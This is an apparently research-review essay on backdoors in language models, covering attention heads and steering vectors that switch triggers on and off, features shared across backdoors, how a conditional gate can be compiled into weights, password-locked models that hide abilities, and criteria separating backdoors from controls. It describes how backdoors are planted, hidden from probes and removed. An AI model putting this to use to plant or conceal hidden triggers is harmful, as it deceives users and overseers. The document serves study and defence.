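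The researchers first averaged each head's output over many triggered prompts. They then ran the model on a clean prompt, replaced one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's answer became. The 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total, became the suspects. Adding up their average outputs gives a "backdoor vector":

V = Σ āᵢⱼ, summed over the 32 selected heads

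Here āᵢⱼ is the average output of head j in layer i on triggered prompts. Yu and colleagues tested the suspected heads by setting the outputs of all 32 to zero on triggered prompts. They tested V by subtracting it from the residual stream at one layer on triggered prompts, and by adding it at one layer on clean prompts. The table shows how often the backdoor's behaviour appeared, in percent. The results for subtracting and adding V are each from the best layer.

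| Model and backdoor | Trigger present | Trigger present, 32 heads removed | Trigger present, V subtracted | No trigger, V added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news label | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, news label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
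| Qwen 2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026) states in its abstract that removing about 3% of heads cuts trigger success by over 90%. The drop was that large in only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2. Removing the heads had very little effect on the fixed refusal in Qwen 2.5.

The vector V was more effective. None of the backdoors fired without the trigger, but adding V made them fire between 27% and 100% of the time even when the trigger was absent. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads had little effect in either direction, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. In several of these models, a single addition to the residual stream can replace the trigger.

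It is less clear whether subtracting V restores a working model. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor* reproduces the fixed-refusal experiments. The original test counted the backdoor as gone if the model stopped producing one exact sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." When V was subtracted at the layer that scored best on this test, 69.5% of Llama 2's answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

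The reproduction used a language model to judge whether each answer was good, and compared the results with the tested model's answers without the trigger. By this measure, subtracting V restored 46% of Llama 2's normal performance, compared with 95% in the original test. For Qwen 2.5, it restored 28%, compared with 75%. Removing 32 heads from Llama 2 restored only about 1%. Removing heads also made both models worse on ordinary questions, and they began to refuse some harmless ones.

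The better measure also changed the choice of layer. In Llama 2, subtracting the vector at layer 11 instead of layer 20 gave ten times as many good answers. So the vector controls the backdoor, but the strongest claims about switching it off are partly due to a test that counted a reworded refusal as a success.

### Inside the French switch

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, a trigger switches the output to French. Kulumba and colleagues traced the trigger's path through the model's 32 layers, numbered from 0. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and on a corrupted copy of it, then copied activations from the triggered run into the corrupted one to see which ones brought the French back.

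The signal forms in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information from the three Latin words into the position of the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20% to 25%. The signal then travels through the middle layers at that one position. In the last layer, the feedforward step converts it into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

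The researchers had trained probes to distinguish French from English text, and the probes identified natural French at every layer. Surprisingly, on triggered prompts, when the model was about to switch to French, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the last token's activation at any one of those layers stopped the switch.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the natural French direction. They couldn't confirm this geometrically, because the natural direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The safer conclusion is that a probe trained on normal French doesn't detect the signal.

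Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, seem at first to report the opposite. They compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases in the 1B, 8B and 24B models, and ranked heads by how much of the difference each one accounted for. They did the same for ordinary French and German text, then compared the top ten heads from each list. In the 8B model, five of the ten heads matched for French and six for German. Across all sizes and languages, about three to six heads matched, far more than chance would produce.

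The two findings may be compatible. In the 8B model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detected only English. The trigger could act through separate components at first and use the normal French ones only near the end of the model. But the studies don't fully match, because Kulumba and colleagues found no clear contribution from individual components between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one at layer 17.

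Removing the shared heads also damaged German output much more than French. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in training that it became a default.

Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller units than heads, using sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

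x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction called a feature, zⱼ is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. For most features, zⱼ is zero. Setting zⱼ to zero removes the feature, and dⱼ can be used as a steering vector.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, the researchers found features in the attention outputs, feedforward outputs and residual stream that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. Only those in the residual stream gave much control over the model's output. In the strongest French run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. Steering with features from attention or feedforward outputs switched at most 2% of clean prompts, so a feature can detect a trigger almost perfectly and still have almost no influence on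 the output.

The results for German were different. Removing the selected features at the same layer cut the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts had almost no effect. A feature from another autoencoder, trained on text without any triggers, did steer the model into German 93% of the time. So the features that the German trigger needs are apparently not enough to produce German by themselves.

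These figures are the best from large searches over settings. In a later run through the layers, steering with French features peaked at 54%.

### One direction or many

Yu and colleagues built a separate vector for each backdoor, but unrelated backdoors might use the same direction. If they do, studying a few known backdoors could teach researchers how to find and disable unknown ones.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for this. It covers six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. For Qwen 3 8B, it compares a clean model with a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts to find which sparse autoencoder features changed most. Both models received the same input, so the differences had to come from the backdoor training.

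They did this for three backdoors: one made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it write a threatening message about watching the user, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then subtracted each of these features in models with four other backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and another made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. The last two made it misread the sentiment of a text; one was installed by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly. The table gives the percentage reduction in trigger success.

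| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Advice by country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Every backdoor responded to at least one feature that the researchers had found in other backdoors, which would be unlikely if each backdoor had a separate mechanism. But no feature worked on all four. F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. F33881 came closest to working on all four, but it removed less than half of the effect in two of them.

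Adding features to clean prompts gave similarly uneven results. Adding F3459 produced the wrong sentiment 89% of the time and the dangerous advice 78% of the time, but hardly ever produced refusals. The sentiment figure is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because it is easy to make a model misread sentiment. Adding a general "misalignment" direction produced the wrong sentiment 100% of the time in both sentiment models, but subtracting it removed less than 4% of the triggered behaviour.

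Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a mean-difference vector, built from triggered and clean prompts. When they applied the vector from one backdoor to the others, it reduced the refusal backdoor by 77%, but it had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor and reduced the weight-edited one by about 2%.

Their best evidence may come from an experiment in which they tried to install backdoors as before, but blocked the shared features during fine-tuning. In Qwen 3 8B, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance, from 89% to 2% for the country trigger and from 100% to 9% for sentiment. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate for the country trigger fell only from 32% to 29%. Fine-tuning seems to rely on these directions in many cases, but it can sometimes install a backdoor without them, and the researchers call the shared subspace "not universal".

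Other results point to partial sharing. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a removal method that plants known backdoors so that an unknown one will cluster with them, then removes the whole cluster. Disabling a single head in the most important layers cut trigger success by 38% to 60%, which suggests a shared bottleneck. By comparison, any single head contributed only 3% to Gaperon's French switch. Antoun and colleagues found that the French and German triggers in the Gaperon models shared no strong features at 1B. At 8B, they shared some in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, with an average overlap of 37%.

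Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the backdoors were inserted. Most of those that share features came from short fine-tuning runs on finished chat models, while Gaperon's came from pretraining, and the weight-edited backdoor in Mahmoud and colleagues' test was also among the hardest to affect. Short fine-tuning runs plausibly reuse directions the model already has, and runs on the same model may well settle on the same ones. One direction can often control one backdoor, and a handful of features can weaken many fine-tuned ones, but nobody has found a single direction that controls every backdoor.

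## Whether the two are the same computation

In several of the models that Yu and colleagues backdoored, adding one vector to the residual stream had the same effect as typing the trigger. This suggests, but does not prove, that a backdoor is just conditional steering built into the weights.

The claim that a conditional intervention and a backdoor are the same computation has three versions. The weakest is that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. A stronger version adds that they go through the same internal steps to produce those outputs. The strongest is that they are the same artefact, so that copying, inspecting or deleting one does the same to the other.

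Two models can have the same outputs and activations but differ in whether an operator can detach a change. Suppose an adapter BA makes a model answer in French. A server can keep the adapter in its own file and compute Wx + BAx, or an engineer can add BA to W once and save the sum. Apart from rounding, the outputs and activations are identical. The operator can detach the adapter in the first case, but in the second, nobody can undo the change without a copy of W or of the adapter.

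### The same outputs

If the gate reads only the prompt, a conditional intervention and a backdoor can mostly produce the same outputs. Serving code can trivially reproduce a backdoored model's outputs by calling that model. Training a backdoor to reproduce a conditional intervention is less exact, because the model has to learn the rule from examples and usually gets some borderline prompts wrong.

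A text search for "harvest moon" fires only on an exact match, while a trained gate can also fire on near matches. Gaperon's French trigger still worked with its three words in a different order. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled its nine tokens across word boundaries, 12% of prompts still favoured French over English, compared with 98% for the real trigger. CAST's gate can also fire on near matches, since it measures how similar a prompt is to a condition. In this respect it is more like a trained trigger than a text search, although CAST and the text search both run on the server.

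Two versions of one rule will therefore tend to agree on ordinary prompts and obvious triggers, and disagree on near misses.

### A gate written as weights

The feedforward step in each layer consists of many hidden units. In the simplest design, each unit takes a reading of the activation, subtracts a threshold, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. One extra unit would add

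v · max(0, c·h − τ)

where c sets what the unit reads, τ is the threshold and v is what the unit writes. This is a gate and a payload in a single unit.

Suppose the first number in an activation measures how strongly the text suggests a harvest moon, and the second measures how French the next words will be. Let c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and τ = 1. For h = (2, 0.5), c·h is 2, which is 1 above the threshold, so the unit adds v and the result is (2, 1.5). For h = (0, 1), c·h is 0, which is below the threshold, so the unit adds nothing.

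A hook with the rule "if c·h is above 1, add v" would give the same two results. An engineer could delete the hook, add this unit to the layer and save the file. So a simple runtime gate can be written as weights, and the model then does the same arithmetic as before.

The match isn't exact for every activation. The unit's output grows with the reading, so (3, 0.5) gets 2v from the unit and only v from the hook. A second unit can correct this. The expression

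k · max(0, c·h − τ) − k · max(0, c·h − τ − 1/k)

is 0 up to τ and exactly 1 from τ + 1/k onwards. With k = 10, the gate goes from shut to fully open as the reading rises from 1 to 1.1.

CAST is more complicated in two ways. First, it tests a cosine, which ignores the activation's length. For (2, 10), c·h is still 2 and the hidden unit still adds v, but the cosine is only about 0.2, so a CAST gate with a threshold of 0.5 would stay shut. This difference matters less in Llama and many other models, which rescale each activation to a standard length before the feedforward step, making the hidden unit's reading proportional to the cosine. Second, CAST ignores the cosine's sign, so a copy would need additional units that read −c.

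The bigger omission is that CAST makes one decision about the prompt and keeps it for the whole answer, while the hidden unit tests each token separately. A word in the middle of a French answer may have nothing to do with the moon, so attention heads would have to carry the signal from the prompt to each new token to keep the gate open. A language switch may need less of this, since a few French words already make more French likely. CAST also reads at one layer and writes at several later ones, so the unit would have to leave a signal in the residual stream for other units to pick up. A transformer can do all of this, but it takes a small circuit instead of one unit.

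The payload is easier to convert than the gate. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula for a layer with weights W and bias b, a constant that the layer adds to its output:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW) h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning can change both the weights W and the bias b, LoRA usually changes only W, and steering changes only b. Adding the same vector at every token is therefore exactly the same as editing the bias. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of each kind of change, all three methods gave curves of much the same shape. The model's preference for the target concept rose steadily and then levelled off, while the quality of its text was best near zero strength. But in this formula the strength m is set from outside the model, and a constant bias has no gate to restrict it to certain inputs.

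Researchers have carried out such conversions on real models. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into weight edits for benign aims such as truthfulness. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering effect permanently into a model's weights, where it stays largely dormant without its trigger. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two kinds. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a harmless triggered behavior into an attached sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder distinguished the two cues for 98.6% of tasks at the best layer of Gemma 3 4B, but for only 9.0% at the median layer.

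### From trained weights to a vector

Going the other way, from trained weights to a steering vector, usually involves an approximation. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with an adapter and ask how the activation at some layer would change if the adapter were attached at a very low strength s:

h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h′/∂s

The derivative, taken at s = 0, is a direction in the residual stream, so it can serve as a steering vector. But it depends on the prompt x, and Kunda and colleagues average it over a set of prompts to get one vector for all of them. The error is small if the activation is nearly linear in s and the derivative varies little between prompts.

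A backdoor looks like the worst case for this method. Suppose an adapter shifts activations by v on prompts that contain "harvest moon" and has no effect on the rest, and that half the prompts contain the phrase. A hook would add the average shift, v/2, on every prompt, so the conversion would keep half the payload and lose the gate that restricts it to prompts with the phrase.

One method can also make changes that the other can't. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small weight changes and small activation changes have nearly the same effect on a feedforward step, provided the steering is applied after that step. The paper's steering method is more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because the change it makes can depend on the activation. On average across tasks and models, its accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of that of full fine-tuning.

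One of their examples shows a remaining difference between retraining and steering. A layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) = max(0, x), so an input of 2 gives 4 and an input of −1 gives −1. Retraining the multiplier on F can change the first output but never the second, because F(−1) is zero. Steering that rescales the layer's whole output changes both by the same factor. Training in both ways at once gave up to 3.8% better results than either alone.

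### Adapters that behave like constant vectors

In practice, many trained adapters are already close to steering vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found this in Gemma 3 12B while studying how a fine-tuned model applies what it has learned to questions unlike its training examples. In one task, the researchers trained the model to choose the riskier of two options in made-up scenarios, without labelling either option as risky, then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. In others, the model had to name a city from its distances to other cities, or describe a function from its inputs and outputs.

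Wang and colleagues put an adapter on a single feedforward layer and recorded the vector BAx that it added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. BAx can in principle differ at every token, but nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter's additions lay along nearly the same line in both texts.

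This comparison didn't include the backdoor task described below. It also ignored the length and sign of the vectors, so an adapter's effect could still be stronger on some tokens than on others, or point in the opposite direction.

The researchers extracted that line from the adapter and used it as an ordinary steering vector. On the function task, the vector worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, though less consistently, and it generalised less well. Vectors they trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on all the tasks without a backdoor. For cities and functions, the code added the vector only at the codename for each one, and this restriction is already a simple gate.

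When Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors for one function from different random starting points, the vectors had the same effect but fairly low cosine similarity with one another. So even within steering, the same behaviour doesn't guarantee the same internal computation.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer much broader evidence. They trained adapters for 26 benchmarks on 18 models, then replaced what each adapter added at each matrix with the average of that addition over many inputs. The average alone kept 85% of the improvement on reasoning and knowledge tasks, 88% on traits such as answering in a given language, and 74% on two arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which the model could learn only from the adapter's training data.

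They also trained one constant vector per layer from scratch. With these vectors, the model's mean accuracy on the reasoning and knowledge tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 for the original model. Each vector is the same for every input, so the frozen model has to compute whatever makes its answers differ from one input to another.

An adapter also learns a part that varies with the input. Keeping only that part, with the average removed, preserved 61% of the improvement on the reasoning and knowledge tasks. None of the 26 benchmarks involved a backdoor. These results make it plausible that the payload of a French trigger is close to a constant shift, but they provide much less evidence about the gate.

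### A condition without a gate in the code

Wang and colleagues also tried a task that seems to need a gate. The model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They trained a single vector, and their code added it to the last token before the answer on every prompt, with or without the trigger. Accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

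They explain this through attention. At the last token, an attention head computes a query from the activation and compares it with a key from each earlier token. The better the match, the more the head copies of that token's value, which is another vector. Adding a steering vector at the last token changes the query. If the new query matches the trigger's key, and the trigger's value points toward risk, the head will add a push toward risk only when the trigger is present.

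The French rule could work the same way. Suppose a head compares the last token with ten earlier tokens and every match score is 0, so each gets 10% of the attention. The steering vector adds (0, 3) to the query. The key for "moon" in "harvest moon" is (0, 2) and every other key is (1, 0), so the score for "moon" rises by 6 and the others stay at 0. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so "moon" now gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%. If the value for "moon" points toward French, the model answers in French. In a prompt without the phrase, none of the scores change, so the head behaves as before.

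To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues copied the last token's queries from the unsteered model into the steered one. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The changed queries are therefore part of the mechanism, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. The test doesn't identify the heads involved or confirm that the trigger's values point toward risk.

The vector also failed a harder test of whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, where its accuracy was lower than the original model's. The adapter failed too, so this isn't evidence that a vector is worse than trained weights. But the vector's success is limited to prompts much like the training data, in one model, where the payload was a choice between two options. That result is too narrow to assume that a constant vector could implement any trigger or control a long answer.

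Even so, the result rules out one easy way of telling the two apart, which is to look for a gate in the serving code. The code adds the vector unconditionally, so a reader might reasonably conclude that there was no gate. The gate exists only when the vector and the original weights run together, since the model doesn't show the conditional behaviour without the vector.

### Two routes to French

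A runtime change and a weight change can perform the same computation, as the hidden unit and the merged adapter show. These two examples don't establish that this is usually so, and Gaperon's French trigger is a case where the computations differ.

A hook with a mean-difference vector pushes activations toward those of natural French text, whereas probes for natural French do not detect Gaperon's trigger in most of the middle and late layers. If an engineer replaced the trained trigger with a hook at layer 15, the answers might be the same, but a few layers later the activations would probably resemble those of French text in the hooked model and those of English text in the model with the trained trigger.

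The routes partly merge near the end, where triggered prompts and ordinary French text use some of the same attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most strongly shared head on triggered prompts with its output on ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 (slight) to 0.80 (strong), depending on the model and language.

An engineer could match the backdoor more closely by building the hook's vector from triggered prompts instead of natural French. Whether conditional steering performs the same computation as a backdoor therefore depends on which vector the hook adds.

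### Where they differ in practice

Even when a conditional intervention and a backdoor perform the same computation, they are different artefacts. The table compares three ways to build the French rule.

| | Hook on the server | One hidden unit added to the weights | Habit trained by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the prompt | The gate can use them | The gate can't, unless the server writes them into the prompt | Same as for the hidden unit |
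| Targeting one user | By account | Only if the input identifies the user | Same as for the hidden unit |
| Withdrawal | Immediate, for everyone the server serves | Requires an edit to every copy | Requires the old weights, in every copy |
| Further training | Leaves the hook in place, though its vector may fit less well | May change or erase it | May change or erase it |
| Location | A few lines of code and a vector | One unit | Usually many components |

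The first two rows follow from the Quebec example, where a trained gate could work only if the server wrote the province into the prompt. But a trained trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that a speaker activates, cites work on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model, or by several short strings spread over a conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights and isn't part of any prompt.

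A trained gate can in principle single out a person by a name or writing style, but anyone else who sent exactly the same input would also open it.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates fine-tuning as hard to reverse and steering as easy. It also rates LoRA as easy to reverse, although a LoRA adapter consists of trained weights. Ease of reversal depends on whether the change is stored separately from the model. A developer who has kept the original weights can reverse fine-tuning by loading them again, but can't reverse it in copies that people have already downloaded.

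Further training can accidentally erase a backdoor, but it can't delete a hook, because the hook is outside the weights. It can still change the activations that the hook reads and writes to, so an operator who fine-tunes a steered model may have to rebuild the steering vector and reset the gate.

The last row of the table is the hardest to settle, because a trained behavior can be spread out in one sense and concentrated in another. Removing the hidden unit removes the French rule completely. But when Khilar took a backdoored model and restored all the weights that a detection method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, though the first eight layers together were.

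Gaperon's French trigger is also spread over many attention heads, but its signal passes through the activation at a single token. This helps explain how adding one vector can turn on a backdoor spread across many weights.

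## What makes a trigger a backdoor rather than a control

If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", a language model will usually answer in Spanish. The phrase triggers a change in the output, just as "harvest moon" does, but nobody would report it as a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give this example in a post about *ToxScreen* (2026), their benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. They accept that the phrase is mechanically a sort of backdoor, and set it aside only because it isn't malicious.

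They conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They argue partly that a model contains an almost endless number of harmless gates, so a search for gates in general would produce mostly false alarms. That seems right. Their claim that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears is less convincing, because a backdoor that never shows in the model's answers may still affect how the model learns. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) reports that a model with backdoors starts with a smaller training error on a new backdoor than a clean model does. This test requires a clean model for comparison, but no knowledge of the payload.

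Knowing the objective also isn't enough to tell whether a string you find is a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues searched for strings that made their models misbehave, many strings that nobody had planted worked too. And people plant some triggers for good reasons.

### Triggers that people train for good reasons

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, but a model might have an ability that it doesn't show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using models with deliberately hidden abilities. The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

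On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one ability could also unlock others, even those behind different passwords.

Greenblatt and colleagues say the main difference between their models and backdoored ones is that their password reveals abilities testers want to see, while a backdoor's trigger produces behaviour testers want to avoid. That difference depends on what the testers want. One of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues later studied as attacks used much the same construction, making a model refuse to work without a password.

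Another legitimate trigger protects a model's safety training. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a small number of harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider adds 11 harmful questions with safe answers to the data, each preceded by a secret string of 150 random tokens. The provider then puts the same string in front of every request. The table gives the percentage of harmful test questions that each model failed to refuse.

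| Model | Before the harmful fine-tuning | After it, no defence | 11 safe examples, no secret string | 11 safe examples with the secret string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.3 | 94.9 | 34.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 14.9 |

The same 11 examples worked much better with a trigger attached, although the defence was far from complete on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the model is harmful by default and the trigger makes it safe. It also combines the two kinds of mechanism, since training puts the gate in the weights but code on the server supplies the trigger. A thief who copied the weights without the trigger would probably get the unsafe version.

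Ownership marks are the oldest of these uses. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give particular wrong labels to a secret set of images. If a rival's model gives the same wrong labels, the owner has good evidence that it is a copy. They openly built the mark as a backdoor, and they define a backdoored model M by two conditions:

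Pr[M(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for ordinary inputs x

Pr[M(x) ≠ t(x)] ≤ ε for inputs x in the trigger set

Here f(x) is the correct label, t(x) is the wrong label the builder chose, and ε is a small error rate. The definition contains nothing about harm, secrecy or permission. It does require a correct answer, which is easy to identify for a stop sign but not for a choice of language. The definition can cover the "harvest moon" rule only if someone decides that English was the right language for those prompts.

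Later work has made marks harder to separate from attacks. Rachapudi and colleagues tested seven earlier methods for removing backdoors, and five of them also erased the owner's mark, as did their own first method. Their second method cut trigger success on Mistral 7B from 93.6% to 1.0% and kept the mark. This seems to distinguish the two, but they assume a mark that resists fine-tuning and editing, and they do not explain how they built it. An attacker could try to make a backdoor equally resistant.

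In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) went further and used the same device for an attack and an ownership mark. The device is a circuit, connected to an image classifier, that checks each input for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. In the attack, a dishonest trainer holds the secret key, and a valid signature makes the circuit replace the classifier's answer with a wrong one. In the ownership mark, the circuit does the same thing, but the owner holds the key. In a third version, only users with a valid signature get the classifier's true answers.

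### Six candidate criteria

Rarity does not reliably separate backdoor triggers from controls. A typical backdoor trigger is rare and ordinary instructions are common, but one trigger in *ToxScreen* is the everyday token "pls", and another is any discussion of Elon Musk, which makes the model write negatively about him. The 150 random tokens that protect a model's safety training are much rarer than either. Rarity mostly affects how likely someone is to find a trigger by accident.

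**Secrecy.** All three legitimate triggers depend on some secrecy, since a user who knew the safety string could try to counteract it and a thief who knew the mark could try to remove it. Publishing a backdoor doesn't turn it into a control. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) analysed eleven real cases, many of them in home routers. In a D-Link router, anyone whose browser identified itself with a particular string could skip the login. The string is now public, but it is still a backdoor in any router that accepts it.

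A backdoor need not cause harm. A company that runs its customer service on a downloaded model could reasonably object if a stranger could switch it to French with one phrase. Even if the switch hurt nobody, it would give the stranger a control that the company never granted. Harm can also occur without a backdoor, as when someone discovers a string that happens to break a model's refusals.

Thomas and Francillon make intent part of their definition. They compare several views of a system, including what the developer planned, what the system actually contains and what the user expects. An intentional backdoor is a hidden function that the developer planned and the system contains, but that the user does not expect. An accidental vulnerability is in the system, but the developer did not plan it and the user does not expect it. They place the deniable backdoor between these two, as a flaw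 that someone may have planted but that is technically indistinguishable from an accident.

They judge intent by how the trigger leads to the payload. A line of code that compares a password with a fixed string can't be an accident. All eleven of their cases were of this explicit kind, so they hold the makers accountable. A bug that lets an overlong input overwrite memory could be accidental or deliberate.

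By this standard, a French rule in server code is hard to deny, much harder than a trained French habit. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking for evidence in the code's change history, as with a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the training data, but the Terminator experiment shows that even that data may look innocent.

Some triggers arise without anyone planting them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) presents natural counterparts of planted backdoors in image models trained on clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of images, where adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can change the answer to "tennis ball". They also planted a trigger that looks natural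 by pasting hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and keeping the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of another animal then made the model more likely to answer "cat".

They conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Existing defences assume, for example, that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. The hat violates the assumption about size, and other attacks violate the other two.

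The French rule could also arise naturally. Suppose a farming magazine in New Brunswick prints each English article about the harvest moon with a French translation below it. A model trained on enough back issues might learn to continue in French after that phrase. An attacker could write the same pages to teach the model to do this.

**Authorisation.** Permission seems a better criterion, but only if it is clear whose permission counts. The companies that put backdoors in their own routers had authorised them, though the people who bought the routers had not. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes that a mechanism counts as a backdoor only if it meets all three parts of a test covering intent, consent and access. Consent is the difficult part for the safety string, because the provider wants the string, the customer who uploads the training data doesn't see it, and a customer who uploaded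 harmful examples would presumably object to it.

**Mismatch with the published description.** An auditor can check this criterion by comparing a model's behaviour with its documentation, but no documentation lists every gate, and "Respond Spanish:" probably appears in none. A developer could also write that the model "may respond differently in some contexts", which would cover almost anything. Gaperon's builders published its switch to French, but if someone passed on the same weights without that notice, the new users would have a hidden trigger.

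### A working definition

None of these criteria is enough alone, but a combination of them works reasonably well. A backdoor is hidden conditional behaviour that someone has placed in a model without the consent of those who rely on it. By this definition the tennis ball is a vulnerability, because nobody placed it there. Users who exploit it may do as much damage as an attacker with a planted trigger, but nobody can be held responsible for planting it.

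People can consent to a trigger without knowing what it is. A buyer can agree to a model's ownership mark without seeing the secret images, but does need to know that the mark exists and roughly what it does. An owner who never mentions the mark has, by this definition, installed a backdoor, though a mild one. Similarly, the provider can keep the tokens in the safety string secret but should tell customers that the safeguard exists.

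Both consent and its absence occur with more than one kind of mechanism. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor that enters when a compiler converts a trained model into a program that the hardware can run. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs. It fits best with runtime changes because the added behaviour comes from the program rather than from training.

| | With consent | Without consent |
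|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Signature check that gives true answers only to registered users (Ngo and colleagues) | Behaviour added by a compromised compiler (*ImpNet*) |
| Weights | Ownership mark that the buyer knows about (Adi and colleagues) | Stop signs misread when they carry a sticker (Gu and colleagues) |

Researchers built all four as demonstrations on their own systems, so the right-hand column describes the situation they were imitating. Moving an example to the other column requires changing who knows about it and agrees to it, but the mechanism may stay the same.

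### How far a measurement could go

The best argument for a technical criterion comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, whereas anyone who finds a natural weakness can exploit it. If a model's behaviour changes only for inputs with a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key, the change is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

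Less exotic backdoors might also differ from natural features in some measurable way. Hughes and colleagues found that planted triggers mostly differed from other successful strings in how sharply they weakened the link between refusal and the weights behind it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead measure how quickly a model learns a feature:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

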